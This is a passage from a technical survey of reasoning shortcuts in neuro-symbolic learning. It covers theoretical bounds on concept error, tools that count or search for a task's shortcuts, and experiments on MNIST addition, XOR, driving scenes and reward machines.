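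$$\mathcal{R}_{RS}(f) = \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}\,[\log p_f(g \mid x)]}_{\text{concept risk}} \;-\; \underbrace{\big(-\mathbb{E}\,[\log p_f(y \mid x; K)]\big)}_{\text{label risk}}$$

(Yang and colleagues subtract the label loss on the training examples. The formula here follows Marconato and colleagues, who average it over all data.)

Suppose the dashcam image from earlier shows a red light and no pedestrian. An extractor that gives 0.9 to "red light" and 0.2 to "pedestrian" assigns the correct combination a probability of 0.72, for a concept loss of 0.33. Its label loss is 0.08, so the gap is 0.25. If the two probabilities are swapped, the correct combination gets only 0.02, and the concept loss rises to 3.91 while the label loss stays at 0.08. If training then makes the swapped extractor more certain, with 0.001 for "red light" and 0.999 for "pedestrian", the label loss falls to 0.001 and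 the concept loss rises to 13.8.

How far this can go depends on how much the labels reveal about the concepts. Yang and colleagues measure this by knowledge complexity, the average number of concept combinations that a label rules out:

$$\mathrm{KC}(K; p^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*(Y)}\Big[\sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{(c, y) \not\models K\}\Big]$$

Marconato and colleagues illustrate it with a version of the driving task in which the car goes only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. These three yes-or-no concepts make eight combinations. "Go" rules out 7 of them and "stop" rules out 1, so if the labels are equally frequent, the complexity is 4. If 90% of the images were labelled "stop", the complexity would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6.

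The complexity would have to be 7 for every label to leave only one possible combination of concepts. Yang and colleagues proved that if it is lower and the network can represent any function from images to concepts, some extractor has zero label risk and infinite concept risk. An average below 7 means that at least one label in the data leaves two or more combinations open. On images with that label, an extractor can put all its probability on a wrong combination that the label allows. The predicted label is still right, but the true combination has probability zero, which makes its negative logarithm, and therefore the concept risk, infinite.

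Concept risk can be unlimited largely because it is defined with a logarithm. An extractor that confidently misreads one image in a thousand has infinite concept risk even if it reads the other 999 perfectly. The theorem is therefore close to the infinite-data result that a wrong extractor can fit the labels perfectly.

Knowledge complexity is also a coarse measure of how ambiguous a task is. Each combination conflicts with every label except its own, so when the labels are equally frequent, the complexity depends only on the number of combinations and labels. For two bits, OR and XOR both have a complexity of 2, below the 3 needed, although an unrestricted network has 26 shortcuts for OR and 15 for XOR.

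To get a finite bound, Yang and colleagues had to restrict the extractor. One of their restrictions caps its confidence, so that on any image the highest concept probability is at most $\eta$ times the lowest. The expected shortcut risk is then at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(|\mathcal{C}| - \mathrm{KC}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln|\mathcal{C}| + \ln \eta,$$

where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of combinations. In the driving example this is 1.73 + ln $\eta$. Most of that protection comes from the cap and not from the rules. An extractor under the cap can never give the truth a probability below $1/(8\eta)$, so its concept risk cannot exceed 2.08 + ln $\eta$ whatever the rules are. For a finite training set the bound has further terms, some of which shrink as $1/\sqrt{N}$ when the number of examples $N$ grows. The 1.73 + ln $\eta$ does not shrink.

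### One network reading each digit

A much stronger guarantee is possible for a shared extractor. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, studied when few label errors guarantee few concept errors for a single network that classifies each of $k$ images separately. They measured risk by counting mistakes instead of taking logarithms, so from here on the concept risk is the share of images that the network misclassifies, and the label risk is the share of examples whose label it gets wrong.

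Their condition on the rules is $k$-unambiguity. Consider inputs that repeat one concept value $k$ times. The rules are $k$-unambiguous if two such inputs with different values always have different labels:

$$c \neq c' \;\Rightarrow\; \beta^*(c, \dots, c) \neq \beta^*(c', \dots, c')$$

Addition of two digits meets the condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 give ten different sums. Multiplication also meets it because the squares of the ten digits are all different. XOR does not meet it because 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 both equal 0.

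Wang and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds for any distribution of images, and this requires the condition. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every example shows the same image of a 0 in both positions. Under XOR the label is always 0, and a network that classifies the image as a 1 never makes a label error, because 1 XOR 1 is also 0. Under addition, the same mistake would give a sum of 2 instead of 0.

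The condition is also sufficient, and for pairs the proof needs only the examples that show the same digit twice. Suppose 4s make up a tenth of the images and the network misreads a fifth of them as 7s. Two 4s come up together in 1% of the examples, and the network reads both as 7 in 4% of those. It therefore answers 14 instead of 8 in 0.04% of all examples. Adding up such contributions for every true value and every mistaken one gives, for $c$ concept values,

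$$\text{concept risk} \;\le\; \sqrt{c(c-1) \times \text{label risk}}$$

With ten digits, $c(c-1)$ is 90, so a label risk of 1% guarantees only that the concept risk is below 95%, which is nearly useless. To guarantee a concept risk of 1%, the network could get at most about one label in 900,000 wrong. For general $k$, the square root becomes a $k$-th root and the constant changes.

The number of training examples that Wang and colleagues prove sufficient reflects this. To bring the concept risk below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to have

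$$m \;\ge\; C_0\,\frac{c^{2k-2}}{\epsilon^k}\left(d \log(6ckd)\,\log\frac{c^{2k-2}}{\epsilon^k} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $C_0$ is an unspecified constant and $d$, the Natarajan dimension, measures how flexible the family of digit-reading networks is. The fraction in front dominates. For ten digits it has these values:

| Target concept risk | Two digits ($k = 2$) | Four digits ($k = 4$) |
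|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 10 billion |
| 5% | 40,000 | 160 billion |
| 1% | 1 million | 100 trillion |

Halving the target multiplies the fraction by 4 for pairs and by 16 for groups of four.

These figures cover every rule that meets the condition, but far fewer examples suffice for addition. Changing one digit always changes the sum, a property that Wang and colleagues call 1-unambiguity. Multiplication lacks it, since a 0 in one position hides any change in the others. When a rule meets the condition and is also 1-unambiguous, the sufficient number of examples grows only as $1/\epsilon$ once $\epsilon$ is small.

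Two-digit addition shows how the properties work together. If the network misreads a share $R$ of the images, it misreads exactly one image of a pair with probability $2R(1-R)$, and the sum is then always wrong. With a label risk of 1%, $2R(1-R)$ can be at most 0.01, so $R$ is either below about 0.5% or above about 99.5%. The square-root bound is weak, but it excludes everything above 95%, so the concept risk is at most about 0.5%. Under XOR, changing one bit also always changes the label, so $R$ must lie in one of the same two ranges. Nothing excludes the upper range for XOR, and that range contains the network that swaps 0 and 1 and misreads every image.

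### What the training data must contain

For this guarantee, Wang and colleagues assume that the $k$ images in each example are drawn independently from the same distribution, that some network in the family gets every label right, and that training finds a network in the family that makes no errors on the training set.

A shared extractor can learn full MNIST addition because the two digits in each pair are drawn independently, so some pairs repeat a digit. A digit that makes up a share $r$ of the images appears in both positions in a share $r^2$ of the pairs. If the ten digits are equally common, each double, such as 4 + 4, makes up 1% of the data, and a training set of 3,000 pairs should contain about 30 of each.

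The toy version, with only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, violates the assumption that digits occur independently. If its four digits did, pairs such as 4 + 4 and 5 + 5 would also appear. More photographs of the same two pairs would not add these missing combinations, so the same 60 assignments would still fit.

The digits in random pairs are independent because a researcher pairs them at random. Other tasks may forbid repetition. A Sudoku row, for example, can't contain the same digit twice, so the examples the proof depends on never arise. The theorem doesn't cover the driving task because lights and pedestrians appear in the same frame.

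### Learning as a naming puzzle

He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, made the same objection about repeated values and proposed a criterion that does not need them. However, they make a stronger assumption about the network, that it gives two images the same output exactly when the images show the same concept. Such a network already groups the images correctly and only has to learn which concept each group shows. They suggest that pre-training can encourage this grouping.

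Naming the groups is a constraint satisfaction problem in which each group takes a concept name from a finite list, and the names must satisfy the conditions set by all the training examples at once. He and Li call this the derived constraint satisfaction problem of the task. They proved that, under their assumptions, the task is learnable exactly when this problem has one solution. If a task is unlearnable, no amount of data guarantees the right names, although a training run may still find them. The toy addition task is unlearnable because 36 of its 60 assignments give each digit a different name.

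He and Li also handle tasks with several solutions. They count the groups whose name differs between solutions and divide this count, $d$, by the number of concept values, $L$. In one of their examples, the network is given only the remainder of the sum after division by 9. The digits 0 and 9 then have the same effect on every label, so a solution can swap their names, while the other eight names are fixed. Here $d/L$ is 2/10, and according to their theorem the concept error, averaged over all the solutions, is at most 20%. In XOR both names can change, so the bound is 100%, which is uninformative.

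The proof of this bound treats the groups as equally large. If 0s and 9s made up half of all images, the solution that swaps them would misread half the images, and the average error rate over the two solutions would be 25%.

Two tasks that each leave the digits ambiguous can together identify them. For example, a network might have to predict the remainders of the same sums after division by 3 and by 4. The remainders after division by 3 allow any digit to be confused with another that differs from it by a multiple of 3, such as 0 with 6. The remainders after division by 4 allow the same confusion for multiples of 4, and they also allow every digit to shift by 2 at once, because the two shifts in a sum add up to 4. The only wrong reading that could satisfy both tasks shifts every digit by 6, counting round a twelve-hour clock. That would turn a 4 into a 10, which is not a digit, so only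 the correct reading remains. With remainders after division by 2 and 3, 0 can still trade places with 6, 1 with 7, 2 with 8 and 3 with 9. He and Li trained networks on both combinations using MNIST images, and the results agreed with this reasoning: the network could learn the digits from division by 3 and 4 but not from division by 2 and 3.

For learnable tasks they give a sample size:

$$N > \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{B}|}{\epsilon}$$

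Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of concept combinations that can occur, and $\kappa$ is a lower limit on the probability of each. If all digits are equally common, two digits make 100 combinations with a probability of 0.01 each, so a target of 1% requires about 920 examples. Four digits require about 138,000. These are roughly the numbers needed for every combination to appear at least once. They are far smaller than the figures of Wang and colleagues because He and Li assume that the network can already tell the digits apart, whereas Wang and colleagues include the examples needed to learn this.

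In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura and colleagues (2026) study when the constraints leave only the intended mapping, though they don't give a sample size. One property they identify is that swapping two concept values never turns one valid mapping into another. According to Marconato and colleagues, this property is necessary but not sufficient for a task to have no shortcuts. For example, when sums keep only their last digit, exactly two mappings are valid, the true one and one that adds 5 to every digit, starting again from 0 after 9. Turning one into the other takes five swaps, so the task has this property but still has a shortcut.

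### Why some concepts are harder than others

Concept risk is an average over all images, so it can be low even when the network nearly always gets one concept wrong. Tsamoura, Wang and Roth (2025), in *Imbalances in Neurosymbolic Learning*, studied such differences in error between concepts, which they call learning imbalances. These also occur in ordinary machine learning when a network sees few examples of a rare class, but in neuro-symbolic learning the rules can cause them even when every class is equally common.

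Their main example, worked through in a 2024 preprint under an earlier title, *On Characterizing and Mitigating Imbalances in Multi-Instance Partial Label Learning*, is a task whose label is the larger of two digits. When the digits are equally frequent, 0 is the hardest to learn and 9 is the easiest. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 gets the label wrong only when both digits are 0, which happens in 1% of pairs. A network that reads every 9 as an 8 gets it wrong whenever a 9 appears, which happens in 19% of pairs. Training therefore corrects mistakes about 9 much more strongly. In the accompanying experiment, 0 was also the hardest digit for the trained network.

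The order of difficulty changes with the data. If the ten possible maxima are equally frequent, both digits must be 0 in a tenth of the pairs, so 0s make up about 32% of the images and 9s only about 5%. 0 then becomes the easiest digit. The next table gives the share of pairs with a wrong label when the network misreads a tenth of the images of one digit.

| Training data | A tenth of 0s read as 1 | A tenth of 9s read as 8 |
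|---|---|---|
| Digits equally frequent | 0.19% | 1.8% |
| Maxima equally frequent | 1.9% | 0.98% |

Tsamoura and colleagues bound such errors in general using tables of confusions, each of which records how often a network reads each value as each other value. Among all possible tables with a given label risk, they search for the one with the worst error on a chosen value. This error is an upper limit for that value alone, and it does not require $k$-unambiguity. According to *Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* (2025), this extends the method to XOR. But the limit is uninformative for XOR, because a table that swaps 0 and 1 has zero label risk. The worst error is therefore 100% however well the network predicts the labels.

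The calculation requires the frequencies of the hidden concepts, which nobody has annotated. Tsamoura and colleagues estimate these frequencies from the labels. In the maximum task, for instance, the share of pairs with the label 0 is the square of the share of 0s among the images.

### What each kind of proof can establish

The maximum task also shows that a finite-data result can reveal a danger that an infinite-data result does not. With a shared extractor and every pair present, the task has no shortcuts, because the maximum of two equal digits is the digit itself. Suppose that only 1% of the images are 0s. Then only one pair in 10,000 contains two 0s, and a network that reads every 0 as a 1 gets 99.99% of the labels right. An infinite-data theorem excludes this network because it is not quite optimal. In practice, an engineer would probably be satisfied with its accuracy, even though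 it cannot detect 0s.

The infinite-data results have an advantage when the system meets combinations that were missing from its training data. Concept risk measures errors on the training distribution, so an extractor that misreads only those combinations has a concept risk of zero, but the count of remappings includes it as a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues point out that a low concept risk excludes every shortcut only if the training data cover all combinations.

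The infinite-data results also apply to any architecture, whereas the sample bound of Wang and colleagues requires an extractor that processes each input separately. Marconato and colleagues describe extending the bound to wider families of extractors as an open problem. No such bound can exist for an unrestricted network on the driving task, because the extractor that swaps the two concepts has a label risk of zero.

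## Counting a task's shortcuts before training

The counting formula depends on the rules, the concept combinations in the training data and the remappings that the network can express. It doesn't require images or network weights, so an engineer can check a task for shortcuts before building a network for it. Counting is difficult because there are so many candidate remappings, already $8^8$, or about 16.8 million, for three yes-or-no concepts.

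### Turning remappings into a formula

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) published a program called countrss, along with a collection of test tasks, in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. The program counts a task's shortcuts by treating the problem as model counting, a standard problem in logic that involves counting the ways to set a formula's true-or-false variables so that the formula is true.

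The variables are the entries of a binary matrix. For the dashcam task, one can write a scene as four bits, which stand for "red light present", "red light absent", "pedestrian present" and "pedestrian absent". A scene with a red light and no pedestrian is then (1, 0, 0, 1). An extractor that exchanges the two concepts acts on it like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

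The result means "no red light, pedestrian present". A correct extractor corresponds to the identity matrix.

The formula is a list of conditions on this matrix. Each column must contain exactly one 1, so that each true value maps to a single predicted value. For every concept combination in the training data, the predicted concepts must lead to the correct label under the rules. A second, smaller matrix records which predicted concept depends on which true one, and the two matrices must agree. Engineers can add other conditions, for instance to represent annotated concepts. Every solution of the formula is a remapping that keeps the labels correct. The correct mapping is always one of the solutions, so a count of 1 means that the task has no shortcuts that the matrix can describe.

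For larger tasks, countrss uses an approximate counter designed by Supratik Chakraborty, Kuldeep Meel and Moshe Vardi. It adds random conditions that each remove about half of the remaining solutions, lists the few that are left, and scales up their number to estimate the total. The user chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. If the true count is $N$, the estimate lies between $N/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $N(1+\varepsilon)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.8$, $\delta = 0.2$ and a true count of 1,000, each run has at least an 80% chance of giving an estimate between 556 and 1,800. The guarantee covers errors from the counter's random choices, but not errors from a formula that describes the wrong network.

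That can easily happen, because the matrix treats each concept separately. It maps "pedestrian present" to the same predicted value whatever else is in the scene, so it cannot represent a network that overlooks pedestrians whenever the light is red. Overlooking them is one of the 26 shortcuts that an unrestricted network has in the driving task, because the car still stops for the light. If each predicted concept must depend on a different true concept, the exchange is the only driving shortcut left to count. The count is complete only for a system that processes each object separately, as a digit reader does.

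Even without the restriction on dependencies, Bortolotti and colleagues' encoding cannot cover all 16.8 million remappings of three bits, although they write that it would cover every remapping. The matrix has six columns with one 1 each, which allows at most $6^6 = 46{,}656$ versions.

They report counts for two rules, AND and XOR, on three handwritten bits. When the training data contain all eight combinations, countrss finds 6 solutions for AND and 24 for XOR. They call all of these shortcuts, but a count by hand confirms that the numbers include the correct reading. There are 6 ways to pair the predicted bits with the true ones, and a network can read each bit in 4 ways (correctly, flipped, always 0 or always 1), which makes $6 \times 4^3 = 384$ candidates. AND gives the right output for all eight combinations only if every bit is read correctly, which leaves one candidate per pairing,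 or 6 in total. XOR also gives the right output when any two bits are flipped, so each pairing has 4 valid candidates, or 24 in total.

With a single training example, XOR has 192 solutions, half of the candidates. If the example's label is 1, AND has 48 solutions, because the network must read all three bits as 1. The other 336 candidates are solutions if the label is 0.

The number of solutions depends as much on the type of network as on the rule. The next table gives this number, including the correct solution, when the data contain all eight combinations. The figures in the middle column come from countrss, and those in the other columns follow from the counting formula.

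| Rule | Unrestricted network | Each bit read separately, pairing unknown | One shared extractor, pairing fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 823,543 | 6 | 1 |
| XOR | 65,536 | 24 | 1 |

For an unrestricted network, AND is the more ambiguous rule by a wide margin. For a network that reads each bit separately, XOR is.

### Searching for a second solution

An engineer who only wants to know whether a task has any shortcuts doesn't need to count them, and can instead exclude the correct solution and search for another. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino take this approach in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. Like He and Li, they treat learning as assigning names to groups of images that the network has already sorted. A mapping from groups to names is valid if it satisfies all the constraints, and any valid mapping other than the intended one is a shortcut.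 Their main results also require the mapping to be one-to-one, so that it uses every name exactly once.

Their first example has four groups, which show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The names of the 0s and the 3s must add up to 3, and so must the names of the 1s and the 2s. The network can read the 0s and 3s as 0 and 3, 3 and 0, 1 and 2, or 2 and 1. Since no two groups can share a name, the remaining two names go to the 1s and 2s, in either order. This gives 4 × 2 = 8 valid mappings, of which 7 are shortcuts. If names could repeat, the 1s and 2s would also have four possible readings, giving 4 × 4 = 16 valid mappings.

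Takemura and colleagues trace such shortcuts to symmetries, which are rearrangements of the names that leave the constraints satisfied. Here, swapping the names 1 and 2 turns the intended mapping into another valid one. They call a set of constraints discriminative if no swap of two names does this. A task without shortcuts must have discriminative constraints, because the intended mapping is the only valid one and any swap changes it.

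Discriminative constraints do not guarantee a unique mapping, because a symmetry can involve more than two names. Suppose there are three groups, showing 0, 1 and 2. The second group's name must be one more than the first's, and the third's one more than the second's, with 0 following 2. The readings (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) are all valid, because rotating all three names breaks no constraint. The constraints are still discriminative, since swapping any two names reverses the cycle and breaks a constraint. They also link all three groups, so such links are not enough either. Takemura and colleagues leave open which general conditions would guarantee a unique mapping, and they check each task by search.

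The search uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver lists every arrangement that a set of rules permits. One rule generates the possible mappings. Others exclude any mapping that violates a constraint, such as one where the names given to the 0s and 3s do not add up to 3. A last rule excludes the intended mapping, so any mapping the solver finds is a shortcut. If it finds none, the intended mapping is the only valid one. The program also checks that the intended mapping satisfies the constraints, which would catch some mistakes in the rules.

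No known method can quickly determine whether a task has shortcuts for every possible task. A shortcut is easy to verify once the solver has found it, but proving that none exists may require an exhaustive search. Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of this kind. Their proof converts an arbitrary logical formula into a task that has one shortcut for each way of making the formula true. A fast audit for all tasks could therefore also quickly test whether any given formula can be true, and computer scientists have sought such a test for decades without success.

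### Eight audits and their repairs

Takemura and colleagues audited eight tasks based on the collection by Bortolotti and colleagues. With the solver capped at 10,000 mappings, each search took less than 0.6 seconds. The first four tasks in the table use handwritten digits, the next two use geometric shapes, and the last two use driving scenes.

| Task | Items to name | Shortcuts if names can repeat | Shortcuts if one-to-one | Constraints added by greedy repair |
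|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

A task with a zero in the one-to-one column can still have shortcuts. MNIST-Half has the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two force the network to read 0 and 1 correctly. But a network that reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3 also gets every sum right, and so does one that reads them as 4, 1 and 2. Both give two different digits the same label, so the one-to-one count excludes them and comes to zero. An ordinary digit reader can give two digits the same label, so the relevant count for it is 2.

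The figures for the last four tasks are weak evidence about the original data sets. Takemura and colleagues built the constraints from two to eight artificial examples per task and cut Kandinsky from 18 concepts to 8. More examples can only remove shortcuts, so the real BDD-OIA data could leave far fewer than 10,000 shortcuts. They say they used so few examples partly because countrss has to generate every true concept combination, and the full Kandinsky task has $3^{18}$ (about 387 million) of these.

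To remove a shortcut that the search finds, the paper's repair method picks an item that the shortcut misnames and adds a constraint that fixes the item's name to the intended one. Then it searches again. In the four-digit example, suppose the first shortcut swaps 1 and 2. Fixing the name of the 1s also settles the 2s, since the two must add up to 3, and leaves two valid mappings. (The paper's introduction gives four, but its worked example correctly gives two.) One is the intended mapping, and the other is a shortcut that swaps 0 and 3, which fixing the name of the 0s removes. One constraint could not have been enough, because every possible name for a group appears in two of the eight valid mappings.

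Each of these constraints is concept supervision, since someone has to specify which images show a 1. For the digit tasks, one or two constraints removed every shortcut. For Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, greedy repair needed 8 and 21, one for every item, which amounted to specifying all the concepts by hand.

Greedy repair did not finish on CLE4EVR or SDD-OIA within 100 rounds, although choosing constraints at random repaired CLE4EVR in 80% of runs. Each greedy round fixes an item that no earlier round had fixed, so 21 rounds should always be enough for 21 items. The failures probably come from how the experiment encoded the task or the repair. Takemura and colleagues connect the SDD-OIA failure with their proof that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known, but greedy repair does not look for the smallest repair.

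### Tasks that unfold over time

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Some rewards depend on a sequence of events. In a grid world modelled on the video game Minecraft, for instance, the agent might have to reach a pickaxe, a patch of lava and a door in any order. An engineer can write this task as an automaton, which has states that record the agent's progress, rules for moving between them, and a reward for each state.

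In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) connected such an automaton to a network that takes a picture of the grid and outputs one of five symbols: pickaxe, gem, door, lava or empty cell. The pictures have no labels, so the network learns the symbols from the rewards instead. A reasoning shortcut is then a renaming of the symbols that leaves the rewards unchanged.

Episodes can have any length, so an auditor cannot directly check a renaming against every possible sequence. Umili and colleagues call a renaming unremovable if it gives the correct rewards for all sequences, because no further data could rule it out. To find these renamings, their algorithm starts with all $5^5 = 3{,}125$ candidates and tests them on sequences of one symbol, then on longer ones. It drops a renaming at the first wrong reward, since any longer sequence with the same beginning would contain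 the same mistake. It stops extending a sequence once the original and renamed versions have both reached states that the automaton can never leave, and it skips any symbol that changes neither version's state. When no sequences are left to extend, the surviving renamings are correct for sequences of every length.

On eight tasks, the algorithm took 0.2 to 1.0 seconds. A brute-force program that compared the original and renamed task for every renaming took 214 to 668 seconds, roughly 650 to 2,400 times as long. All eight tasks had only five symbols, though. The algorithm starts from the full list of renamings, which would have 10 billion entries for ten symbols.

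The counts ranged from 4 to 54 and, like those from countrss, include the correct solution. They are easy to check by hand. If the agent must visit two items in any order, the network can swap those two and give each of the other three symbols the name of any of the three, so there are $2 \times 3^3 = 54$ renamings. If the order matters, the network can't swap the two items, and 27 renamings remain.

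An agent that swaps the symbols for pickaxes and doors loses no reward when it may visit them in any order, because the automaton still tracks its progress correctly. This fits the training results of Umili and colleagues, where agents that had to learn the symbols earned nearly as much reward as agents that received the true ones, even though every task had shortcuts. But Umili and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of the learned symbols, so the experiment does not show how often the agents had swapped any.

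The swap causes errors when the agent gets a new task. If told to visit the pickaxe and then the door, the agent would go to the door first. Of the 54 renamings that work for the unordered task, the 27 that include the swap fail on the ordered one.

Training on several tasks at once can prevent this. Suppose one task is to visit $a$ before $b$ and to visit $c$, and another is to visit $d$. The first task does not distinguish $d$ from a fifth symbol, $e$, so it has 4 valid renamings. The second has 256, but only the correct renaming is valid for both tasks. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) trained agents on many such tasks together, in a grid world and in a continuous navigation environment. The agents performed about as well on unseen tasks as agents given the true symbols.

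### What an audit requires and leaves open

An auditor has to know which concept combinations occur in the training data, but under label supervision this information is usually missing because nobody has annotated the concepts. Umili and colleagues assume that every combination occurs, which gives a minimum count, since missing combinations can add shortcuts but never remove them. Takemura and colleagues work from a few known examples, which gives a maximum count.

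The concepts must also be complete, and the rules must assign each combination of concepts a single label. According to Bortolotti and colleagues, countrss can handle every task in their collection except BDD-OIA, which uses real dashcam images. It can handle their synthetic substitute, SDD-OIA, because a program generated the scenes from a known list of concepts.

A correct count of a task's shortcuts does not predict which solution a network will learn. When the task is to visit three items in any order, 24 renamings are valid whether the agent is rewarded for each step of progress or only for completing the task. But Umili and colleagues found that very sparse rewards worked poorly for learning the symbols. An agent rewarded only on completion learns nothing from a failed episode, and after a success it cannot tell which of the three items it reached last.

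## Experiments on whether trained networks take shortcuts

The main experiments on how often trained networks take shortcuts date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores apply to systems of that period. All of them use correct, fixed rules and data that include the true concepts. The researchers train the networks on the labels alone, then compare the predicted concepts with the true ones.

### How to measure wrong concepts

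Most of these studies report an F1 score. For a concept such as "pedestrian", it combines the share of the network's "pedestrian" outputs that are right with the share of real pedestrians that the network finds. Plain accuracy can mislead when a concept is rare. If 5% of scenes contain a pedestrian, a network that never reports one is 95% accurate, but its F1 score for pedestrians is 0. The studies usually report the average F1 over all labels or all concepts.

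Researchers use a confusion matrix to see which mistake the network makes, because a low average does not show this. The matrix is a table with a row for each true value and a column for each predicted one. A correct extractor fills only the diagonal. An extractor that swaps 4s and 9s fills the "9" cell in the row for 4 and the "4" cell in the row for 9. An extractor that reads both as 9 leaves the "4" column empty.

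Bortolotti and colleagues turned the empty columns into a measure called concept collapse:

$$\mathrm{Cls}(C) = 1 - \frac{p}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of columns in the confusion matrix $C$, and $p$ is the number of columns with a nonzero entry, so $p/m$ is the share of available symbols that the network uses. In the dashcam task, red lights and pedestrians make four combinations. If "red light" activates for either one and "pedestrian" never activates, the network outputs only two of the four, and the collapse is 0.5. If the network swaps the two concepts, it still outputs all four, so the collapse is 0, the same as for a correct extractor. High collapse can reveal merged concepts, but a low value is no evidence that the network has named them correctly.

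The measure has two further weaknesses. A single prediction is enough to count a symbol as used. And when the test data lack some values, the measure can report collapse where there is none, because $m$ counts every value that occurs among either the true or the predicted ones. For example, if the test images show only the digits 0 to 4 and a network maps them one-to-one to 5 to 9, $m$ is 10 and $p$ is 5, so the collapse is 0.5 even though the network distinguishes all five digits.

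### Training on every combination

In the paper that introduced the counting formula, Marconato and colleagues first tested MNIST addition and three-bit XOR, two tasks whose training data contain every combination of concepts. The XOR network received the three true bits as input rather than images, and only had to pass them on. They trained three designs from different random starting weights until they had 30 runs of each that fit the labels almost perfectly, then checked how many of those runs had learned a shortcut.

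| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit XOR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST addition | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |

(A share of 82.9% does not correspond to a whole number of runs out of 30. It fits 29 out of 35, so that group was probably a little larger.)

These runs did not require a predicted concept to depend on one particular bit or digit. When Marconato and colleagues added that restriction, the share of shortcuts fell to 0% for every design on both tasks. This is because only the correct reading fits the labels of either task with a shared extractor, whereas an unrestricted network has about $5 \times 10^{78}$ readings that fit the sums alone. A few unrestricted networks still learned the correct reading of the digits, which would be practically impossible if training picked among the readings at random.

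DeepProbLog normally uses the same extractor to read each digit, so it can learn ordinary MNIST addition without digit labels. Marconato and colleagues confirmed this in their continual-learning paper, using a data set with nearly all the possible sums. When trained on the whole data set at once, DeepProbLog got about 96% of the sums and 99% of the digits right.

Reading each image separately helps less when every position has its own network. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this on XOR with four handwritten bits. Over five runs, DeepProbLog predicted 99% of the labels correctly but only 51% of the bits. The collapse was 0.01 because the networks used both symbols but attached them to the wrong images.

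Flipping an even number of bits never changes the XOR label. With four bits, one reading flips none, six flip two and one flips all four, so eight readings fit. Bortolotti and colleagues took the accuracy of about 50% to mean that the networks had no preference between the right reading and the shortcut. But the standard deviation between runs was only 6 percentage points. If some runs had read every bit correctly and others had read every bit wrongly, their accuracies would have been near 100% and 0%. Most likely, all five runs flipped two of the four bits. Six of the eight readings flip two bits, so this result would not be surprising even if training chose among the eight at random.

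### Training with combinations missing

A shared extractor becomes vulnerable when the training data lack some combinations. The continual-learning paper includes a task in which the only even-digit examples are 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. As soon as the network has settled on a reading for the 6, these sums determine the other four digits. If it reads 6 as 5, it must read 0 as 1 to get the first sum right, then 4 as 5, 8 as 7 and 2 as 3. Since every reading has to lie between 0 and 9, six possibilities remain:

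| 0 read as | 2 read as | 4 read as | 6 read as | 8 read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Each of the five shortcuts gets every digit wrong. A network cannot misread just one digit, because that error would make a sum wrong unless an error on another digit offset it.

Marconato and colleagues report that trained networks very often learn the reading in the last row. They suggest this happens because a handwritten 4 looks like a 9, and the sums then determine the remaining digits. They did not test this explanation, and at least one other is possible: the last row is the only shortcut that assigns a different value to each of the five digits.

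The counting paper extends the idea to MNIST-EvenOdd, whose training data contain 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. If the odd pairs leave six readings open, as the even pairs do, there are 6 × 6 − 1 = 35 shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues found the same number when they audited a reduced version of the task. Marconato and colleagues trained each design ten times, using a network that reads each digit separately. Bortolotti and colleagues later ran two of the designs on this task, also ten times each.

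| Design | Study | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Marconato and colleagues | 85.1% | 0.1% |
| DeepProbLog | Bortolotti and colleagues | 94% | 6% |
| Semantic Loss | Marconato and colleagues | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Marconato and colleagues | 98.1% | 0.3% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Bortolotti and colleagues | 66% | 5% |

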